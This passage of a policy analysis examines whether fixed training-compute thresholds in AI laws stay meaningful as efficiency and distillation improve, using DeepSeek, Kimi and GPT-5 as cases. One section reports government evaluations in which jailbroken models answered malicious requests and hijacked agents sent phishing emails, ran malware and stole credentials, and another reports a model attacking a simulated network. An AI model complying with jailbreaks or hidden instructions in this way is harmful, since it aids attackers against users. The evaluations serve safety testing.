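These omissions affect the legal count less than they affect the price. California's definition adds a developer's later training to the original run, so R1's count starts with V3's 3.3×10^24 operations. R1's extra chip-hours are about 5% of V3's, which leaves R1 far below either cutoff. The definition doesn't mention trial experiments on other models, so a drafter who wanted to count them would have to include them explicitly.

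### What the models could do

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1%. DeepSeek reported 49.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 51.1% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored higher than all three on a mathematics test, lower than Claude on software engineering, and lower than both GPT-4o and Claude on factual knowledge in English. DeepSeek chose these tests itself, but the review *LLMs4All* (2025) similarly puts V3 level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1's reasoning level with that of OpenAI's o1.

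Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest comparison because Meta also published the model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, estimates that training it took 3.8×10^25 operations, more than 11 times V3's total. Llama came out five months earlier than V3 and did worse on most of DeepSeek's tests, but the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to Llama and not to V3.

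In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, the best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

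DeepSeek's models weren't especially cheap to use either. One US model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. Low training compute doesn't guarantee a low price per answer, which also depends on how much text the model writes.

CAISI found the largest differences in security. It made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the US ones to follow the hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked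 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The evaluation was hardly disinterested. The Commerce Secretary presented its results as proof that "American AI dominates", and it measured, among other things, how often a model repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. But nothing in the announcement suggests that the jailbreak results depended on the politics, and they matter for compute thresholds because training compute doesn't measure how readily a model complies with malicious requests. A model that answers nearly every such request could help an attacker more than a stronger model that refuses.

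### Counts for newer models

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, have moved closer to the EU cutoff but not to the American one. The DeepSeek (2026) model card lists their parameters but not their training tokens or compute. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the token counts as 33 trillion for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, and 32 trillion for V4-Flash, which has 13 billion.

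The formula gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. This figure leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and then trained one model to imitate them all. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to process very long texts. Together these could easily add more than 3%, so V4-Pro is probably above the EU threshold. An outsider can't be sure, and the answer may depend on whether the count includes the specialist models.

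Training V4-Flash took about 2.5×10^24 operations, fewer than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a late member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek also reports that V4-Flash roughly matches GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to reason at length before answering. That claim may be generous, but V4-Flash would need 40 times as much training compute to reach the US cutoff.

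*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained the first version of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. That comes to about 3.0×10^24 operations. Moonshot then trained the model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to produce K2.5, which brought the total to about 5.9×10^24.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is much larger. It has 2.78 trillion parameters, 104.2 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K3*, study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report. Even without a token count, the formula shows that K3 would pass the EU cutoff after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as the first K2 used, and the US cutoff after 160 trillion, almost five times as many as V4-Pro used. Its training compute very likely falls between the two cutoffs.

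The table sets these beside some leading US models. Epoch AI made the outside estimates in mid-2025, and the precision labels are its own.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Above the EU cutoff only | Outside estimate, high-precision |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | Below both | Formula |
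| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Above both | Outside estimate, high-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Above the EU cutoff; unclear for the US | Outside estimate, low-precision |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8×10^24 | Below both | Formula (22 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Above the EU cutoff; unclear for the US | Outside estimate, speculative |
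| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0×10^24 | Below both | Formula |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 2.5×10^24 | Below both | Formula |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 | Just below the EU cutoff before post-training | Formula |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 2×10^25 | Probably above the EU cutoff only | Formula, assuming as many tokens as V4-Pro |

Grok 3 exceeded 10^26 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), though some commentators in 2025 and 2026 still claimed that no model had. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80. The projection counts separate training runs, so V3 and R1 would count as one model.

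Most leading US developers publish neither parameter nor token counts, so Epoch often has to estimate their models' training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, had used 1.0×10^24 operations, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was 4.6×10^24. Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, had used 7.9×10^24, but the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Efficient models score as well as models trained with more compute, so a regulator can't reliably infer from a model's performance whether it is over a legal threshold.

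### Whether GPT-5 is above the US cutoff

OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the strongest models when it came out in August 2025, and it may have used less than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how that could happen. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 rather than wait until it could apply them to a larger one.

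The post gives no total for GPT-5, so the figure of 6.6×10^25 that some people attribute to Epoch deserves caution. It is also slightly higher than Epoch's mid-2025 estimate of 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5, although Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is right, GPT-5 is below the US cutoff. But if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5 used 1.4×10^26, which is above the cutoff, and GPT-5 could be on either side of it.

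Other evidence suggests that strong US models have been below the threshold. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1×10^25, so those models used less than 6.3×10^25. Epoch also thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably used less than 10^25. It expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, so more recent flagships may well be over the threshold. When a model's details are secret, only the developer can do the calculation properly, and the state has to accept the developer's figure or demand its records.

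### Whether DeepSeek was anything unusual

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the excitement about DeepSeek by arguing that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's steady fall in costs. He estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, and said V3 performed like US models seven to ten months older. Amodei was writing about a competitor and arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his argument has some support.

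The support for the first half is mixed. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in mid-2024, used 11 or 12 times V3's compute. A fourfold yearly fall wouldn't produce a gap that size in six or seven months. However, Epoch based both estimates on test scores, the method that overstated DeepSeek-V2's compute more than fourfold. If the American models were similarly efficient, most of the gap would disappear.

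The claim that DeepSeek trails the US frontier has held up better. CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro and found it about eight months behind, with performance similar to GPT-5's. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, but CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

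CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher, and it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

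That large gap rebuts the claim that DeepSeek had caught up with the best American companies, but it is a much weaker defense of compute thresholds. If V3 was ordinary progress, other developers can be expected to make the same progress, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods for them to use. A model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how many better models exist. GPT-5 came out the month before California enacted SB 53. Within eight months, anyone could download a model about as capable, trained with roughly a tenth of the statute's compute threshold.

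The lag also varies by skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar to a US model from six months earlier in general ability, but to one from only four months earlier in hacking. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so the size test in the state laws would exempt the company from the heavier duties even if one of its models crossed the compute cutoff.

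A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated corporate network that had no active defenders. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. On a separate test, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. Because K3 was probably trained with less than 10^26 operations, even such an attack would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

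If the strongest models are above the cutoff, the lag lets governments use reports from their developers to anticipate what models trained with less compute will be able to do some months later. CAISI can also test models like K3 and V4-Pro even if no law requires anything of their developers, because anyone can download them. It couldn't test a model like Model B if the company kept the weights private and declined to cooperate.

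## Estimating how quickly efficiency gains outdate a fixed cutoff

DeepSeek's V4-Pro caught up with GPT-5 in eight months, and other developers will catch up with other models. How soon they can do it below a legal cutoff depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the training compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

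C / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 / log₁₀(g) years. That is 2.1 years if g is 3, and just under seven months if g is 60.

Suppose that Model A's ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus currently takes 2×10^26 operations. At g = 3, a developer could get the same ability at the US cutoff of 10^26 after seven and a half months, and at the EU cutoff of 10^25 after 2.7 years. At g = 60, it would take two months to reach the US cutoff and nine months to reach the EU cutoff.

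Published estimates cover about that range. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether AI research could become self-accelerating and found that estimates of efficiency progress varied more than those of any other input.

### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho's team used language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model relating size, training text and release date to error in predicting text. The team found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months. The study covered only initial training, not fine-tuning or training in reasoning. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any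 given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the estimates, Ho concedes that the criticism may be devastating.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different measure of capability. They put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, then assumed that

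capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

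The estimate of k comes from only 12 Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which of them are used. The first two generations imply yearly efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, so less of the improvement in AI is attributed to compute and more to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a similar weakness. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates a gain of 3.5 times a year, but it relies on just two model families.

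The estimate near 60 is Aaron Scher's, from 2025. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a given capability falls after some model first reaches it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and the slope gave the yearly factor by which compute fell. The median across levels was 16, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57. Scher's overall guess, allowing for the method's faults, was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

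One critic objected that the result depended largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many researchers think Meta and xAI made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If so, almost any later model of similar ability would look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the calculation without those two models. The average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point.

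The method is still fragile. The rates at individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000, and the highest comes from less than seven months of data. Developers have also become better at training for benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. The data also omit models whose compute is secret, such as OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. Including o1 would make the fall in compute look slower.

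| Estimate | What it measures | Compute falls each year by a factor of | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text, initial training only, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 years |
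| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Falling compute at fixed capability levels | 10 (2 to 400) | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Catch-up on ten benchmarks | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up on ten benchmarks | 57 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1 year |

Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a legal cutoff, because a drafter wants to know when somebody will match a covered model with less compute, whether through a better algorithm, cleaner data or another model's outputs. That favors the higher estimates, but 60 can't be right for more than a short period. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure just over three years ago. If g had been 60 since then, a developer could now match a 10^26-operation model of that time with 3×10^20 operations, about a thousandth of what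 OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody has come close to doing that. At g = 10 the figure would be 8×10^22, which is ambitious but not absurd, and at g = 3 it would be 3.3×10^24, about what DeepSeek used for V3.

Progress in running models, rather than training them, also suggests a figure below 60. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Ho's guess of 10 for training therefore seems a sensible planning figure, with 3 as the cautious case for anyone arguing that a cutoff will last.

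### Whether gains appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that efficiency improves equally for training runs of every size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found an efficiency gain that grows with the size of the run. The paper compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that the transformer replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute with either design.

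Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the switch to transformers and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period may have been only 20-fold.

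Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how researchers estimating the historical rate could therefore mistake the growing benefit of one good algorithm for a steady flow of new ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, recent models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% each year simply because the models get bigger, but relative to an ordinary transformer they show only a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that progress with model size and the amount of data held fixed is only about 1.6 times a year.

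The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the curves by several powers of ten. In an earlier study, Ho's team looked for the same effect in their data and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data or cover reasoning models. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

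Even if past efficiency gains helped large training runs more than small ones, small runs might catch up later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that with fixed compute they might find methods suited to small ones. Finding new methods doesn't always take much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half took no more operations to develop than GPT-2 took to train. That count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates the compute that innovation requires.

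This dispute matters less for a cutoff of 10^26 operations, because a company training just under it has nearly all the benefits of scale. The 2023 runs at the top of Gundlach and colleagues' curves used about 10^22 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about 250 times that and was still far below both legal cutoffs. If some efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a university group or a hobbyist would progress more slowly, but the companies most likely to produce a dangerous model under the threshold would not.

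Secrecy may slow those companies somewhat more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading developers can keep their best methods and data to themselves. This would delay smaller developers but not stop them, as long as some progress is shared. DeepSeek counteracts such secrecy by routinely publishing its methods.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, because it becomes cheaper to train. The performance effect lets the developers with the most money keep advancing, because a given budget buys a more capable model.

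Pilz and colleagues imagine a new capability reaching the largest developers first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally academics and individuals. By then the largest developers have moved on to something better. Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in money, which combines the gains from better algorithms and cheaper chips. A drafter needs to separate the two because better algorithms bring a capability below a compute cutoff, while cheaper chips don't change the number of operations. Cheaper chips do let more developers afford to train models above the cutoff.

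The two effects can be large at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. Suppose a leading developer starts with a run of 2×10^26 operations and keeps up that growth for two years, and g is 3. Its latest run would then use 3.4×10^27 operations and produce a model that would have taken 3×10^28 at the start. By then, a smaller developer could match the original model with 2.2×10^25 operations.

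If a law is about absolute harm, the access effect matters most. A virus that kills 50 people is just as deadly when someone else has a much better model. To keep covering every model that could help make it, the cutoff would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to train such a model. The leaders' advantage helps somewhat because they can build defenses, such as tools that detect cyberattacks by weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities favor the attacker. For example, defenders with a very good model for predicting protein structures may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

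The compute needed to cause some harms is already widely available. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute used for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. That could supply a large disinformation campaign, though this harm is far less severe than the mass deaths that the state laws cover. A cutoff low enough to prevent such a campaign would also cover much ordinary research and business.

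The performance effect matters more for a law about the most advanced models, because such a law is meant to reveal early what new systems can do, and the largest developers will usually find out first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under that definition, a model can leave the frontier without becoming less dangerous. A fixed compute cutoff becomes outdated for this kind of law when it covers many models that are no longer advanced, which is a reason to raise it. The cutoff can also miss a leading model that was trained efficiently, as the US cutoff may have missed GPT-5.

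The same gain in efficiency is therefore a reason to lower the cutoff in a law that targets dangerous models and to raise it in a law that targets the leading ones. California's SB 53 is awkward because it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage but applies only to "frontier" models. Its cutoff cannot keep tracking both the compute needed to build a dangerous model and the compute used to train the leading models.

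### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for any fixed number to work. Better data, distillation and new designs keep changing how much capability a unit of compute produces. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can show that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than somewhere else. And a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can have the same operation count as one trained to answer them.

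Much of her evidence concerns small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. These comparisons count parameters rather than training compute, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a large one on little text. The comparisons still show that an outsider can't judge a model's ability from its size.

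Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is tied to risk only loosely, through prediction error and capability, so they recommend it only as a first filter. They expect this relationship to weaken gradually, because improvements made after initial training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

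Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, adds that thresholds are meant to catch dangerous abilities that no model has yet, and that these would probably appear first in the models with the most compute. That argument was good in 2024 but is weaker now that OpenAI has released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 and probably used less compute. The argument also covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability. The article leaves open whether thresholds should later rise as the leading models use more compute, or fall as that ability takes less compute to reach.

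Defenders of compute thresholds make the stronger case about using them as a first filter, since Hooker's evidence doesn't show that a model trained with 10^22 operations is as likely to be dangerous as one trained with 10^27. But they assume that regulators will keep adjusting the cutoff and won't rely on it alone. The Institute for Law & AI thinks any threshold will inevitably become obsolete, and wants the law to allow quick and easy updates from the start. These arguments don't support keeping the cutoff at its 2023 level of 10^26 operations without any further test.

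### How to tell that a cutoff is outdated

A drafter can test a cutoff by choosing a reference model above it, recording that model's scores, and checking every few months for the least compute anyone has used to match them. For a law about absolute harm, the scores should include tests of how well the model can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the reference should stay the same for years. For a law about the most advanced models, the reference should change whenever a better model comes out.

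Grok 3 makes a good reference because it was the first model above the US cutoff. Its successor, Grok 4, scores below GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and in the US government's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5. DeepSeek had therefore passed Grok 3's general level by April 2026 with a model below the cutoff. Not counting post-training, V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of Grok 3's compute, which implies a g of at least 27 over the 14 months since Grok 3's release. A more efficient reference model would give a lower rate, since xAI probably used more compute than it needed.

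Much of the data for such a test is public. Epoch AI keeps a capabilities index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. According to its *AI software progress* page, the index covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which led in September 2026 with a score of 166. A general index can't replace tests for specific dangerous capabilities, because it can miss a model that is unusually good at one of them, as GLM-5.2 was at hacking.

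Compute is the harder part to compare, because most leading US companies keep the necessary figures secret. The cutoff is outdated if a regulator finds a published model that matches the reference with compute below the cutoff. Even if the regulator finds none, the cutoff may be outdated, because one of those companies may have such a model.

Regulators should also check more often when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of capability gains, and detection usually took two to three months. On real data, they found that the pace had nearly doubled around April 2024, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed, and a faster pace can come from more compute as well as better methods. After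 an alarm, regulators should therefore look again for the model that matches the reference with the least training compute before they change the cutoff.

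## Checking whether the law counts distilled models

Model B needed so little compute partly because its developer trained it on a stronger model's outputs. Training that stronger model may have taken dozens of times as many operations. Whether any of those operations count toward Model B's total depends on the wording of the law, and New York's original bill, the current state laws and the EU's guidelines all treat them differently.

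### How a student learns from its teacher

Distillation starts with a set of questions, such as math problems or programming tasks. The teacher model answers each one, often several times, and may first write out its reasoning (a "reasoning trace"). The developer throws away wrong or badly written answers, then trains the student model to predict the text it kept token by token, as a model learns from ordinary text.

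*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes one such dataset. DeepSeek took several answers to each question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It checked many of them with fixed rules and had V3 compare others with a reference answer. It also dropped answers whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other subjects. The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. V3's initial training used more than 3,000 times as much text.

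An older form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. The finished text contains only "Canberra", but a student trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Lima. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that, strictly speaking, only this older method is distillation. It also says R1's students learned from probabilities, though DeepSeek's paper describes a dataset of text samples.

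A developer can get the full probabilities from its own model or an open-weight one, but companies that sell access to a private model usually give customers little more than text, which anyone with an account can collect. A clause that defined distillation as training on the full probabilities would therefore miss most distillation from a competitor's private model.

### The models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers

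DeepSeek released six student models with R1 in January 2025. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek built them on models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The table compares the Qwen students with larger models on a high school math competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of math problems (MATH-500) and a set of science questions (GPQA Diamond). DeepSeek ran the tests or compiled the results itself.

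| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion parameters | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
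| Student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat V3, a model with 20 times as many parameters, on all three tests. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at math, though it was much worse at science. Distillation into a small model seems to preserve math ability better than scientific knowledge.

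DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model to reason by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. That version scored only 47.0% on AIME, according to results collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so training on R1's answers worked far better. Distillation can also work with very little data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites another 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, whose developers used just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition math by up to 27%.

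### How little distillation adds to the count

Alibaba trained the base of the 32-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 18 trillion tokens. The model has 32.5 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24

For one pass through R1's 4.3 billion tokens, it gives:

6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.4 × 10^20

The distillation adds 0.02% to the total. If the samples had averaged 8,000 tokens, the distillation would have taken about 1.2×10^21 operations and added less than 0.04%. Three passes through the actual data would add 0.07%.

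The student's total is about the same as R1's, because Alibaba had already used as much compute on the base model as DeepSeek had on V3. Distillation turned an ordinary model into a strong reasoner with almost no increase in its operation count, but here it didn't save training compute relative to R1. The 14-billion-parameter student is a better example of a saving. Its base model took about 1.6×10^24 operations, less than half of R1's total, and the student kept most of R1's math ability.

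A developer with a model anywhere below a compute threshold can therefore improve it by distillation with almost no risk of crossing the threshold, even if the law counts every operation the student performs.

### What a student fails to learn

Epoch AI asked whether distillation could let a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute catch up with them. It concluded that a distilled model could probably match a broad range of a leading model's abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. Another clue is that human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall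 of facts.

Epoch AI also doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same range of abilities. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Leading companies can keep their best models private, which leaves competitors with weaker teachers.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested when reasoning traces are worth the extra compute. They had a large Qwen model, the teacher, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each set of answers. Across 18 benchmarks, students of the same size usually did better when trained on reasoning traces. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4% on open-ended math, slightly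 above a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. But even the largest student trained on traces scored 74.7%, well short of the teacher's 92.1%.

The traces were also 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them took more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared students with equal training compute, those trained on plain answers usually did as well or better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers used a fifth of the compute to match a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces. Traces were worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

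That fivefold saving can only refer to the distillation stage, since the original training run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice the compute of a 3-billion-parameter one on the same text. A legal count that includes the original run would therefore reverse the ranking of the two students. The longer traces add to a developer's expenses but hardly affect whether the law covers a model.

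How reassuring these limits are depends on the law's purpose. They suggest that distillation alone won't let a small company match the leaders' overall abilities, which matters for a law about the most advanced models. A law meant to prevent harm from any model, however it compares with the leaders, also needs to account for narrow abilities, where Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute needed by much more. On MATH, the models distilled from R1 matched models with far more initial training, in some cases over 100 times as much, while on GPQA Diamond the difference was only severalfold. Helping with a biological weapon probably takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so neither test is a good guide to how well distillation would transfer that ability.

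### Distillation without the teacher's permission

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models. OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek in a February memo to a US House committee. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't easily check the claims.

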